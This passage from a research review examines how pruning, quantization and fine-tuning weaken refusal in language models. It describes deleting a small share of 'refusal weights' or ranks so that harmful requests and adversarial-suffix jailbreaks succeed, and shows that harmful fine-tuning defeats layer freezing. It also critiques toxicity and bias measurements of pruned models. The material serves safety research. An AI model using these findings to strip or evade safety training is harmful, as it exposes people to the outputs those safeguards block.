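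The unsafe rates are probably too low, both before and after pruning. Llama Guard 4 catches only 69% of unsafe text in its developer's own tests. Si and colleagues also counted a response as safe if it contained any of a list of phrases, including the single word "illegal", so a harmful answer that warned the act was illegal would pass. Llama Guard 4 was also used to choose the examples for pruning, which could favour the pruned models. However, it agreed with GPT-5 mini on 84% of responses, and these errors alone could hardly explain the fall in the unsafe rate from 22.8% to 1.2%.

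A long safety instruction in the prompt did better than pruning on some measures. It eliminated unsafe responses from Mistral-7B and left utility at 7.33, compared with 7.13 for the pruned model. But it raised over-refusal to 59.7%, and anyone running the model could remove it. It also added 775 tokens to every request, whereas pruning adds no overhead when the model runs.

Because the method needs no gradients, it also works on a model that is already quantized. After pruning, the 8-bit version of Mistral-7B gave unsafe responses 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the full-precision version. It over-refused slightly less and had the same utility. Si and colleagues did not test 4-bit models, where rounding changes the weights much more.

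## Refusal can depend on a small share of the weights

Refusal weights are weights whose deletion weakens refusal far more than general ability. Wei and colleagues looked for them in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 Chat. After they deleted less than 3% of the smaller model's weights, it refused less than 10% of harmful requests, down from essentially all of them. Its average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Wei and colleagues suggest that this dependence on few weights may explain why safety training is so easy to undo. It might also explain why ordinary pruning weakens refusal, but only if ordinary pruning deletes these particular weights, which the experiment did not test.

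### Deleting weights and ranks

Wei and colleagues scored how much each weight mattered for refusals and, separately, for answers to ordinary instructions. They deleted the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Orgad and colleagues later used the same kind of subtraction to find harmful-answer weights. Wei and colleagues then tested the pruned models on 100 harmful requests under three conditions: plain, with an adversarial suffix, and with manipulated word sampling. For manipulated sampling, they drew five responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one lacked a refusal phrase.

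| Model | Weights deleted | Plain requests | With suffix | Manipulated sampling | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| 7 billion | 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.72% | 18% | 91% | 87% | 0.60 |
| 13 billion | 1.72% | 96% | 98% | 92% | 0.54 |

As weights were removed, the models lost their resistance to attacks well before they stopped refusing plain requests. With 0.86% of its weights gone, the smaller model still refused 94% of plain requests and had lost no accuracy, but nearly every request with an attack suffix succeeded. A developer who checked only plain requests and benchmark scores would have noticed almost nothing. The original 13-billion-parameter model had resisted every suffix, so the 91% attack success rate after the deletion came entirely from removing weights.

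Wei and colleagues also removed ranks. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each of which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of these simple matrices that add up to it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) has rank 1 because it equals the column (1, 3) times the row (1, 2). Changing the 6 to a 7 raises the rank to 2. The researchers removed the simple matrices that contributed most to refusals, excluding any part that also mattered for ordinary answers.

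Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, raised the success rate of the two attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model to between 88% and 100%, while accuracy stayed between 0.57 and 0.59. Plain requests succeeded only 65 to 71% of the time, so the figure of over 90% applies to plain requests only when individual weights are removed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, plain requests succeeded 30 to 41% of the time after most of the published rank removals. After one removal they succeeded 91% of the time, but accuracy fell to 0.52.

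Removing a small share of the ranks can change every weight a little, because even one component grid covers the whole matrix. The rank experiment therefore shows that refusal depends on few independent directions of change, whereas the other experiment shows that it depends on few individual weights.

### Overlap with general ability

The subtraction turned out to be essential. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that scored highest for refusals, without sparing those that ordinary answers needed, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing just the single most important rank reduced it to 0.38. Three of the six tests offer two choices and the others usually four, so guessing would give an average of

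(3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.375

The model stopped refusing requests, but it could no longer write proper sentences, so it could not have written a refusal. The weights that matter most for refusing are evidently also important for using language at all.

The ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones is even more widespread. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads. More than half were over 95% accurate, and the worst was 78% accurate. Yet deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less selectively than deleting the refusal weights did. A part of the model can contain information about harm even if refusal doesn't depend on it.

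Wei and colleagues also deleted the weights that scored lowest for refusals. This made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly more resistant to attacks. In the 13-billion-parameter model, resistance to manipulated sampling improved slightly with SNIP scores but declined with Wanda scores. They suggest that the lowest-scoring weights may undermine safety.

Their scores cannot show this because they have no sign. The lowest scores go to weights that barely affect refusals either way. A simpler explanation is that pruning preserves refusals when the calibration data consists of refusals, as Chhabra and Khalili later found. Consistent with this, the 7-billion-parameter model still refused nearly all plain requests after losing up to 55% of its weights.

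### How much ability the models kept

A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 looks modest, but guessing already earns 0.375. The share of above-chance performance that survived was

(0.51 − 0.375) / (0.58 − 0.375) = 0.135 / 0.205 ≈ 0.66

so the model lost about a third of it. The smaller deletion of 0.86% and the rank removals cost little or nothing by this measure. However, all six tests ask the model to choose among given answers. None of them requires it to write an explanation, do a calculation in several steps or follow detailed instructions, so accuracy could stay the same while these abilities declined.

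The attack success rates may also overstate how dangerous the pruned models were, because any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, compared phrase matching with the safety classifier Llama Guard on 91,090 responses to harmful requests. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 responses. In 92% of those, or nearly a tenth of all responses, the classifier rated the response safe even though it contained no refusal phrase. The share could be higher or lower for Wei and colleagues' models, because Wei and colleagues damaged them by deletion instead of fine-tuning.

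Better measurements on newer models support the main result. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues applied the same deletion method to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 11% | 100% | 19% |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 63% | 69% | 64% |
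| Average on multiple-choice tests | 63% | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The pruned models' answers to harmful requests scored 0.78 and 0.64 out of 1 on the StrongREJECT classifier, so missing refusal phrases cannot explain the whole effect. The models scored only slightly lower on the question-answering tests of general ability, but the rise in perplexity shows broader damage.

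The deletions also made the models worse at judging what is harmful. Before pruning, both models correctly labelled at least 98% of harmful requests and at least 98% of harmless ones. After pruning, Qwen labelled only 18% of harmful requests as harmful, and Llama labelled 63% of harmless requests as harmful. The comparison is inexact because the test supplied the start of the models' replies only before pruning, but this difference is unlikely to account for errors this large.

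### Whether ordinary pruning deletes refusal weights

Wei and colleagues' method excludes the weights most useful for ordinary answers, but the weights it selects need not be among the least useful. If 100 weights were ranked from most to least useful and the top ten excluded, a refusal weight could rank anywhere from 11th to 100th. Ordinary pruning at 50% sparsity deletes the weights ranked 51st to 100th, so a refusal weight ranked 15th would survive.

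Some evidence suggests that many refusal weights rank fairly high in usefulness. Deleting 2.41% of Llama-2 Chat's weights reduced its accuracy by seven points. When Sun and colleagues used Wanda to delete half the weights of the base version of Llama-2-7B, accuracy on a similar set of tests fell by only 3.5 points. If refusal weights were among the least useful, deleting them should have reduced accuracy by less than 3.5 points. The 0.86% deletion is more compatible with the idea that ordinary pruning removes refusal weights, since it did not reduce accuracy but still made the model vulnerable to suffixes.

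The scoring formulas also give a reason to doubt that idea. Every Wanda score depends on the weight's size, so a large weight tends to score high on any text. Weights that score high on refusals are therefore likely to score above average on web text too, unless their inputs are nearly inactive there.

Researchers could settle the question by counting how many refusal weights Wanda deletes at 50% sparsity with ordinary web text as its input. If the two rankings were unrelated, Wanda would delete about half of the refusal weights. A much larger share would mean that ordinary pruning selectively removes them. A smaller share would suggest that refusal weakens mainly for other reasons, such as errors elsewhere in the model that change the inputs to the refusal weights.

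### Freezing refusal weights during fine-tuning

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, keeping those weights fixed during later training might protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights that scored highest for refusals, then fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary, harmless instructions, which is known to erode refusal. The table shows how often plain harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

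| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably with ten fine-tuning examples, but hardly at all with 50 or 100, even when two thirds of the model was frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. There may also be a simpler explanation, which is that training changes earlier layers, so the frozen weights receive different inputs and have a different effect.

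Lee and colleagues tested freezing more directly in 2026, on six models from four families. They fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Then they ran both versions on the same text and, at every token of the response, replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state at one layer with the original's. Replacing the state at an early layer had little effect, but refusals returned abruptly once the replaced layer was beyond a certain depth. This suggested that the layers up to that depth were the ones to protect.

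The researchers froze all of those layers, 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the fine-tuning. After 100 harmful examples, none of the six models refused more than 3% of requests, compared with at least 91% before fine-tuning. In Llama, the original model's internal state could now restore refusal at layers 27 and 28 instead of layer 15, which suggests that fine-tuning had disabled refusal well above the frozen layers. Even when researchers correctly identify where refusal broke down, protecting that place may not prevent it from breaking down elsewhere.

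Freezing still reduced the share of responses that Llama Guard rated unsafe in all six models. In OLMo-2-13B, the share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the additional safe responses contained a legal or ethical warning instead of a standard refusal. Freezing also protected Llama's refusals when there were ten harmful examples, but not when there were 25. When 5% of a larger training set was harmful, Llama still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused at most 14%. Freezing could therefore help a company that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its fine-tuning data, but it would not protect against someone who chooses the data.

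### Does refusal have a location?

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, report that refusal weights are even more concentrated. The paper concerns models stored on phones and other devices, where a hardware fault could alter weights and affect every later response. Using a method based on Wei and colleagues', they deleted refusal weights from different parts of Llama-2-7B Chat. The original model had 52.2% accuracy on their set of short benchmarks.

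| Where they deleted weights | Share of the model | Plain requests | With suffix | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All matrices | 2.95% | 91% | 97% | 47.1% |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.87% | 86% | 94% | 49.7% |
| One type of feed-forward matrix | 0.19% | 53% | 56% | 51.6% |
| One type of attention matrix | 0.04% | 20% | 14% | 52.0% |

Deleting 0.19% of the weights, all from one type of matrix, let more than half of the harmful requests succeed. Accuracy barely changed, though the benchmarks are too small to measure a difference of half a point reliably. Karamat and Chamon conclude that refusal depends especially on this type of matrix. But deleting about a fifth as many weights from the attention matrix produced more than a third as many successes on plain requests, so the difference may partly reflect how many weights they removed from each. They have not yet compared the deletions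 with random ones, and they scored responses by checking for refusal phrases.

The experiment also provides little evidence about actual hardware faults. In a model with 7 billion weights, 0.19% is about 13 million, but a practical attack on a device's memory would have to work by changing only a few bits. Karamat and Chamon simulated the deletions in software and present them as a way to narrow the search for dangerous faults.

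Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested whether certain weights are enough to produce refusals, which deletion cannot show. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a similar model without that training. Their larger experiment used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. They judged the responses by reading them all themselves instead of matching phrases.

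| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attention layers | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 61 | 33 |
| Feed-forward layers in the best group of four blocks | 13 | 1 |
| Feed-forward layers in the best six of seven groups | 64 | 23 |

No small part of the model transferred most of the refusals. The best group of four blocks transferred only 13, whereas Orgad and colleagues could disable refusal by deleting weights in five to seven consecutive blocks. It seems much easier to disable refusal by changing one part of a model than to rebuild it from one part. The groups also interacted. Adding the seventh group reduced refusals of harmful requests from 64 to 61 and raised refusals of harmless ones from 23 to 33.

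In both pairs of models that Zong and colleagues studied, the third group of blocks from the start performed best. In the second pair, however, that group transferred at most two refusals out of 30, so the agreement is weak evidence that refusal has a common location.

The most direct challenge to localisation comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied five Llama and Qwen models, and looked for directions of weight change that belong to safety alone. To find candidates, they subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either maths problems or harmful answers and measured how much of the new change Δ lay along those directions:

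E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here P keeps only the part of the change along the candidate directions. E was about the same for harmful training and maths training, but it should have been higher for harmful training if these directions were specific to safety. The researchers then trained models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers and removed the candidate directions from the resulting change. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. They concluded that safety is entangled with general learning and that filtering out directions is unlikely to protect safety without a similar loss of ability.

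This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' results on single weights. A few per cent of the weights, scattered across a matrix, can affect a very large number of directions, so refusal could depend on few weights even if no small set of directions is used only for refusal. It conflicts more directly with their rank experiment, since ranks are directions too, but the two papers selected directions differently. Wei and colleagues chose theirs by how the model behaves while writing refusals and excluded those needed for ordinary answers. Ponkshe and colleagues took the main directions of everything that changed in training, which would include much besides refusal. Applying both methods to the same models, with the same tests of maths and harmfulness, would show how much of the disagreement comes from how the directions were selected.

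Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful prompts and maths prompts activate largely the same directions inside a model. But two kinds of prompt can share most of their directions and still differ consistently along one. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on each original model's internal states and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions that no longer refused. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the classifier ranked the harmful one higher between 75% and 99.5% of the time. However, base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so models learn this distinction mostly in their initial training, and it is little evidence of where safety training put refusal.

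The evidence fits a limited form of localisation, in which changes to a small share of the weights can weaken refusal even though refusal is not contained in a separate part of the model. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, similarly accepts that some refusal behaviour may be modular but rejects the conclusion that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

### Feed-forward and attention layers

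Wei and colleagues found that refusal and general ability were easier to separate in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers. They listed the weights most important for each and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = weights on both lists / weights on at least one list

Two lists of 100 weights with 20 in common have an index of 20/180, or 0.11. The index was lower in the feed-forward layers, and comparing ranks gave the same result. Hasan and colleagues improved Llama-2's resistance to jailbreaks most by pruning its attention layers, which at first seems to conflict with this finding. If refusal is more separate in the feed-forward layers, one might expect changes there to improve it more.

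The two results are consistent because ordinary pruning methods such as Wanda keep the weights that matter for general text. In the attention layers, many of these weights also matter for refusal, so keeping them protects refusal too. In the feed-forward layers, more of the refusal weights are outside this group, so pruning is more likely to delete them. Greater separation between refusal weights and general-ability weights would then make refusal more vulnerable to ordinary pruning.

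This explains why pruning attention layers might do little harm, but not why it increased refusals. The increase needs another cause, such as the sharper attention that Hasan and colleagues measured. The explanation is also untested, and the number of weights may matter as much as their role. At the same sparsity, Hasan and colleagues removed about twice as many weights from the feed-forward layers as from the attention layers. Zong and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. The feed-forward layers of their main model hold about seven times as many weights as its attention layers, and copying the feed-forward layers transferred between seven and eight times as many refusals as copying the attention layers.

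A fairer experiment would prune the attention layers and the feed-forward layers separately, using ordinary web text to choose the same number of weights to delete from each, and count how many of the deleted weights were refusal weights. If the explanation is right, pruning the feed-forward layers should delete more refusal weights than pruning the attention layers, and the model should then refuse fewer harmful requests.

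## Toxic text and social bias in pruned models

A pruned model can look less toxic because it no longer writes proper sentences. Toxicity classifiers detect insults, threats and slurs, and garbled text contains few of them. Social bias scores can also be misleading, because a model that no longer understands the questions has to guess, and guessing changes its score even if stereotypes influence its answers no more than before. After allowing for both effects, the best-supported finding is that heavily pruned models often stop answering "unknown" when a question has no answer. There is much less evidence that pruning strengthens stereotypes.

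Research on older models had already produced conflicting results. According to *Debias-SparseGPT*, Guangxuan Xu and Qingyuan Hu found in 2022 that pruning could make toxic and stereotyped output less likely, while Ramesh and colleagues found in 2023 that compression widened performance gaps between demographic groups. The 2023 study covered only encoder models, which are mainly used to classify text rather than write it.

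### Broken text counts as harmless

Xu and colleagues tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on example instructions and answers. They used four pruning methods: magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM, which is similar to Wanda but also uses gradients to score weights. With each method, they pruned every model to six sparsities from 10% to 60%, and to the 2:4 and 4:8 patterns. They stopped at 60% because the models' writing deteriorated drastically beyond that. They also quantized each model with three methods, which brought the total to 35 compressed versions per model.

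One of the toxicity tests was ToxiGen, which has 6,016 prompts designed to provoke subtle hate speech about 13 groups. Each model continued each prompt for up to 100 tokens, and OpenAI's moderation tool classified the continuations. The table gives the percentage of Llama-2-13B's continuations that were toxic, which was 9.4% for the unpruned model.

| Sparsity | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | GBLM |
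| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 60% | 3.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 8.1 |

Only magnitude pruning ended with a very low score. Xu and colleagues explain that the heavily pruned model's output was hardly language any more, so the classifier found nothing offensive in it. Suppose that a share c of the continuations is readable, that a share t of the readable ones is toxic, and that the classifier passes everything else. Then

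measured toxicity = c · t

A model whose readable text is toxic 10% of the time would have a measured toxicity rate of only 3.3% if two thirds of its output were gibberish that counted as non-toxic. Xu and colleagues did not count how many continuations were unreadable, so the size of this effect in their results is unknown.

A second test gives strong further evidence of the breakdown. Xu and colleagues sampled 10,000 prompts that mention people from various groups, and a classifier labeled whether each continuation showed negative regard, meaning a lack of respect. For the unpruned Llama-2-13B, between 15% and 41% of continuations showed negative regard in each of twelve categories, such as race, age and disability. After magnitude pruning to 60% sparsity, the share was at most 1.6% in any category. A model that still wrote normally would be very unlikely to improve that much from pruning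 at this level.

Toxicity rose under Wanda and SparseGPT. The study's general conclusion that compression may reduce toxic output therefore fits magnitude pruning much better than the methods developers are likely to choose. The unpruned model scored 9.4%, while the quantized and lightly pruned versions all scored between 7.3% and 8.4%, so the baseline may be slightly too high and the rise larger than it looks.

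Perplexity was a poor predictor of whether toxicity would rise or fall. In the 2:4 pattern, magnitude pruning and SparseGPT left Llama-2-13B with almost the same perplexity on Wikipedia text (8.9 and 9.1), but 6.6% of the magnitude-pruned model's continuations were toxic, compared with 10.7% for SparseGPT. A better test would assess readability separately and report toxicity only among the readable continuations, much as Elluru and colleagues did for refusals.

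### Choosing between two people

Multiple-choice bias tests avoid some of these problems because the model only has to pick an answer. The standard *BBQ* score for disambiguated questions is 2*s* − 1, where *s* is the share of stereotyped answers among those other than "unknown".

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions. In 50 of them the right answer fits the stereotype, and the model gets 45 right and picks the other person in 5. In the other 50 the right answer contradicts the stereotype, and the model gets 40 right and picks the stereotyped person in 10. That makes 45 + 10 = 55 stereotyped answers, so the score is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. This equals the gap between the model's accuracies on the two kinds of question, 90% and 80%. The score always equals this gap when a model never answers "unknown" and the two kinds of question are equally common.

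For ambiguous questions, BBQ multiplies this score by the share of answers other than "unknown", all of which count as wrong. The following example uses an invented model that answers 100 ambiguous questions before and after pruning.

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | BBQ score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 90 | 8 | 2 | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| After | 30 | 35 | 35 | 0.70 × 0 = 0 |

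The number of stereotyped answers more than quadruples, while the BBQ score falls to zero. Before pruning, the model rarely picked a person, but usually followed the stereotype when it did. Afterwards it picks a person most of the time, with no preference for the stereotyped one. A study that reported only one of these numbers would mislead its readers. *BBQ* also warns that a score near zero does not prove a model is unbiased, because each category uses a small set of templates about stereotypes in the United States.

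Xu and colleagues print simpler ratios as their formulas, but their published values fit the standard scores better. For Llama-2-13B, they report 82.6% accuracy on disambiguated questions and a bias of 0.08. The stereotyped answer is correct in half of these questions, so a model this accurate must give it at least a third of the time. Under the printed ratio, however, 0.08 would mean that only 8% of the answers other than "unknown" were stereotyped. On the standard scale, it means an accuracy gap of roughly eight points, which is plausible.

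As sparsity increased, the 13-billion-weight models became much less accurate on disambiguated questions, and Xu and colleagues report that the models' bias scores rose. UnQover scores stayed fairly level under every method except magnitude pruning. The evidence for a rise is weaker in the smaller model shown in the table, a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 that the researchers fine-tuned themselves and then pruned to 50% sparsity.

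| | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 66.6% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Magnitude | 49.1% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| SparseGPT | 56.6% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Wanda | 58.6% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| GBLM | 61.4% | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Accuracy dropped by 5 to 18 points, but bias on disambiguated questions fell under all four methods. Bias on ambiguous questions barely changed, except under GBLM, where it fell. The model's UnQover score for gender and occupation stayed between 0.72 and 0.74, compared with 0.73 before pruning. These results support the claim that pruning does not remove bias better than the claim that pruning increases it.

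These models also rarely answered "unknown" before pruning, so pruning could not make them much less cautious. The unpruned Llama-2-13B gave that answer to only 17% of ambiguous questions, and Tülu-2-13B to only 21%, while random guessing would give 33%. Newer models choose "unknown" much more often, so pruning can reduce their caution in a way that Xu and colleagues could hardly have detected.

### Averages and single groups

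In individual BBQ categories, Xu and colleagues found that adding ten points of sparsity could change the bias score for one group considerably while the average hardly moved. The changes followed no clear pattern. Quantization had similarly uneven effects. Storing Llama-2-13B in 8 bits raised its bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2.

Some of this irregularity may be noise. In another test, the researchers measured how positive the models' text about different religions was, on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama-2-13B's score for atheism was 0.21 after SparseGPT had removed 30% of the weights, −0.20 at 40% and 0.14 at 50%. A real effect of removing more weights would be unlikely to change sign twice. Pruning the same model several times with different calibration samples could help distinguish noise from a real shift.

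The regard test gives more consistent results. The table shows the percentage of continuations with negative regard in five of the twelve categories, before pruning and at 60% sparsity.

| | Llama-2-13B, unpruned | SparseGPT | Wanda | Tülu-2-13B, unpruned | SparseGPT | Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 18.8 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Nationality | 15.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
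| Gender | 35.3 | 25.5 | 23.2 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 14.1 |
| Disability | 31.5 | 37.9 | 34.5 | 2.5 | 11.9 | 17.6 |
| Sexual orientation | 40.6 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 4.4 | 16.4 | 14.3 |

In Llama-2, negative regard fell by more than half for race and nationality but rose for disability. The changes for sexual orientation could be chance, since the reported percentages imply fewer than 300 prompts in that category. In Tülu-2, negative regard hardly changed for race and nationality, at least doubled for gender, and rose much more for disability and sexual orientation. Averaging the Llama-2 results would make the pruned model look more respectful overall and hide the increase for disability.

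The increases in Tülu-2 also show that pruning does not reliably make a model's text less harmful. The moderation tool flagged almost none of Tülu-2's text as toxic before or after pruning, and its highest average on ToxiGen was 0.8%. But its text became more disrespectful towards several groups. Before pruning, Tülu-2 showed far less negative regard than its base model, and pruning may have undone part of this improvement from fine-tuning. This is a guess, which could be tested by comparing the two models' text. The regard classifier might also mistake some broken sentences for disrespectful ones.

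### African American English

Xu and colleagues compared how well the models predicted African American English and standard English. They used tweets that earlier researchers had classified as African American or White-aligned English, and two collections of books. The table gives perplexities for the tweets. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

| | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
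| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B, unpruned | 27.4 | 19.0 | 1.44 |
| Wanda, 50% | 32.8 | 23.1 | 1.42 |
| Wanda, 60% | 62.5 | 47.9 | 1.31 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 37.5 | 25.4 | 1.47 |
| Llama-2-7B, unpruned | 29.7 | 20.2 | 1.47 |
| Wanda, 50% | 36.6 | 24.6 | 1.49 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 379.8 | 122.5 | 3.10 |

The models predicted White-aligned tweets better than African American ones both before and after pruning. Xu and colleagues point out that at 50% sparsity, Llama-2-13B still predicted White-aligned tweets better than the full model predicted African American ones. They argue that a model half the size could therefore serve one group of speakers better than the full model serves another. However, the two sets of tweets can differ in topic and spelling as well as dialect, so one may simply be harder to predict.

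The gap widened in absolute terms, from 8.4 to 14.6 in the larger model under Wanda at 60%. But the ratio is a fairer comparison, because perplexity grows exponentially with a model's average prediction error, and the ratio fell slightly. The exception is magnitude pruning of the 7-billion-weight model, which more than doubled the ratio for tweets. The same pruning reduced the ratio for books from 1.38 to 1.23, so the damage was not consistently greater for African American English.

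### More stereotypes or fewer "unknown" answers

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested three newer chat models that usually answer "unknown" when they should. Before pruning, Gemma-2-9B did so for 93% of ambiguous questions, Phi-3.5-mini for 80% and Mistral-7B v0.3 for 61%. They pruned each model using three separate methods (random, magnitude and Wanda), each at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity. They then asked every version 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions about age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. They asked each question five times, with a little randomness in the sampling, and collected about 2.4 million answers in total.

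The main measure is the share of valid answers that follow the stereotype, and the second is the share that are "unknown". A model that picks among the three options at random scores 33% on both.

Random pruning soon made the models unusable. At 30% sparsity, Mistral's perplexity rose from 4.4 to more than 41,000, and about a third of its answers were stereotyped, the share expected from guessing. The scoring program could count even nonsensical output as an answer, because it fell back on the first valid answer letter it found. Wanda damaged the models' language far less.

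| | Perplexity: unpruned → 50% → 70% | Stereotyped answers: unpruned → 50% → 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.9 → 13.1 → 67.7 | 6.5% → 6.5% → 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4 → 4.5 → 7.1 | 28.2% → 51.9% → 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4 → 5.7 → 19.4 | 14.9% → 14.4% → 38.1% |

Rath and Maliakkal argue that, paradoxically, Wanda is the most dangerous of the three methods because it preserves fluent language while increasing bias, so the usual quality checks miss the problem. Their main example is Mistral at 50%, where perplexity rose by 3.5% and stereotyped answers by 84%.

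The other models did not show the same pattern. At 50% sparsity, Wanda left the overall share of stereotyped answers in Gemma and Phi almost unchanged. Magnitude pruning was worse for Phi, raising stereotyped answers to between 32% and 35% in every category. At 70% sparsity, stereotyped answers rose in all three models, but perplexity also rose, by 63% in Mistral and more than sevenfold in Gemma, so a developer who checked perplexity would have noticed a problem.

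The larger question is whether the increase reflects stronger stereotypes or only fewer "unknown" answers. On ambiguous questions, "unknown" is the only correct answer, so a fall in accuracy and a fall in "unknown" answers are the same thing. To separate that fall from a change in stereotyping, one can divide the stereotyped share by the share of all answers that name a person:

stereotyped share of named answers = stereotyped share / (1 − "unknown" share)

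A model that picks between the two people at random gets 50%. The table shows the results of this calculation for the published figures, along with the standard BBQ score.

| | Stereotyped | "Unknown" | Stereotyped share of named answers | BBQ score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, unpruned | 6.5% | 92.9% | 92% | 0.06 |
| Gemma, Wanda 70% | 33.2% | 33.7% | 50% | 0.00 |
| Mistral, unpruned | 28.2% | 60.5% | 71% | 0.17 |
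| Mistral, Wanda 70% | 40.5% | 26.5% | 55% | 0.08 |
| Phi, unpruned | 14.9% | 79.8% | 74% | 0.10 |
| Phi, Wanda 70% | 38.1% | 27.0% | 52% | 0.03 |

At 70% sparsity, all three models named a person far more often but followed the stereotype less consistently when they did. Gemma's answers split almost exactly into thirds, as they would if it were guessing. By the standard BBQ score, bias fell in every model. (The calculation assumes that both published shares average the five categories in the same way. If the "unknown" share instead pools all the questions, the unpruned models' shares of stereotyped answers would be about 66%, 70% and 68%, which are still well above 50%.)

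This is consistent with the original *BBQ* results, in which stronger models' errors on ambiguous questions followed stereotypes more often, from 56% of errors for the weakest model to 77% for the strongest. Knowing a stereotype requires some knowledge of language and society, which a badly damaged model may also lose.

Mistral at 50% sparsity is different. A stereotyped share of 51.9% is well above the 33% expected from guessing among three options, but a model that never answered "unknown" and tossed a coin would reach 50%. The categories are more informative. Mistral gave stereotyped answers to 62% of questions about age and 59% of those about socioeconomic status, which is more than coin-tossing could explain. Rath and Maliakkal also report that "unknown" answers declined steadily as sparsity increased. If so, Mistral still answered "unknown" at least 26.5% of the time at 50%, and at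 least

0.519 / (1 − 0.265) ≈ 71%

of its named answers were stereotyped. Its stereotypes were therefore about as strong as before pruning, or stronger, and it applied them to many more questions. Its BBQ score would have risen from 0.17 to at least 0.30. This is the best evidence in the study that pruning can increase biased answers in a model that still works, but it comes from one model at one sparsity.

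Rath and Maliakkal also tracked individual questions. They selected those for which the unpruned model had given no stereotyped answer in five tries, and counted how many received at least one after pruning. With Wanda at 70%, the proportion was 59% for Gemma, 55% for Mistral and 48% for Phi. The researchers describe these answers as newly biased behaviour. Guessing alone could produce similar numbers, however. Five independent guesses among three options would include a stereotyped answer with probability

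1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

A model that guessed once and repeated itself four times would do so 33% of the time. Sampling randomness was low, so a guessing model would probably fall between these values, as all three models did. At 10% sparsity the proportion was 0.2% to 1.1%, so ordinary variation between runs cannot explain the change.

The study's statistical tests do not settle the matter either. Of 180 comparisons between pruned and unpruned models, 141 were significant at the 0.05 level, but a third of the comparisons involved random pruning, and the tests counted decreases as well as increases. Wanda at 50%, for example, reduced Phi's stereotyped answers about age from 30% to 22%. The five answers to each question are also not independent, so treating them as separate evidence overstates the certainty of small differences.

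A better test would use BBQ's disambiguated questions, which Rath and Maliakkal left out. If pruning only damages comprehension, accuracy should fall about equally whether the right answer fits the stereotype or contradicts it. If a pruned model relies more on stereotypes, accuracy should fall further when the right answer contradicts the stereotype.

On Apple computers, models pruned this way took up as much storage as the originals and answered no faster.

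### The same tests on nine models

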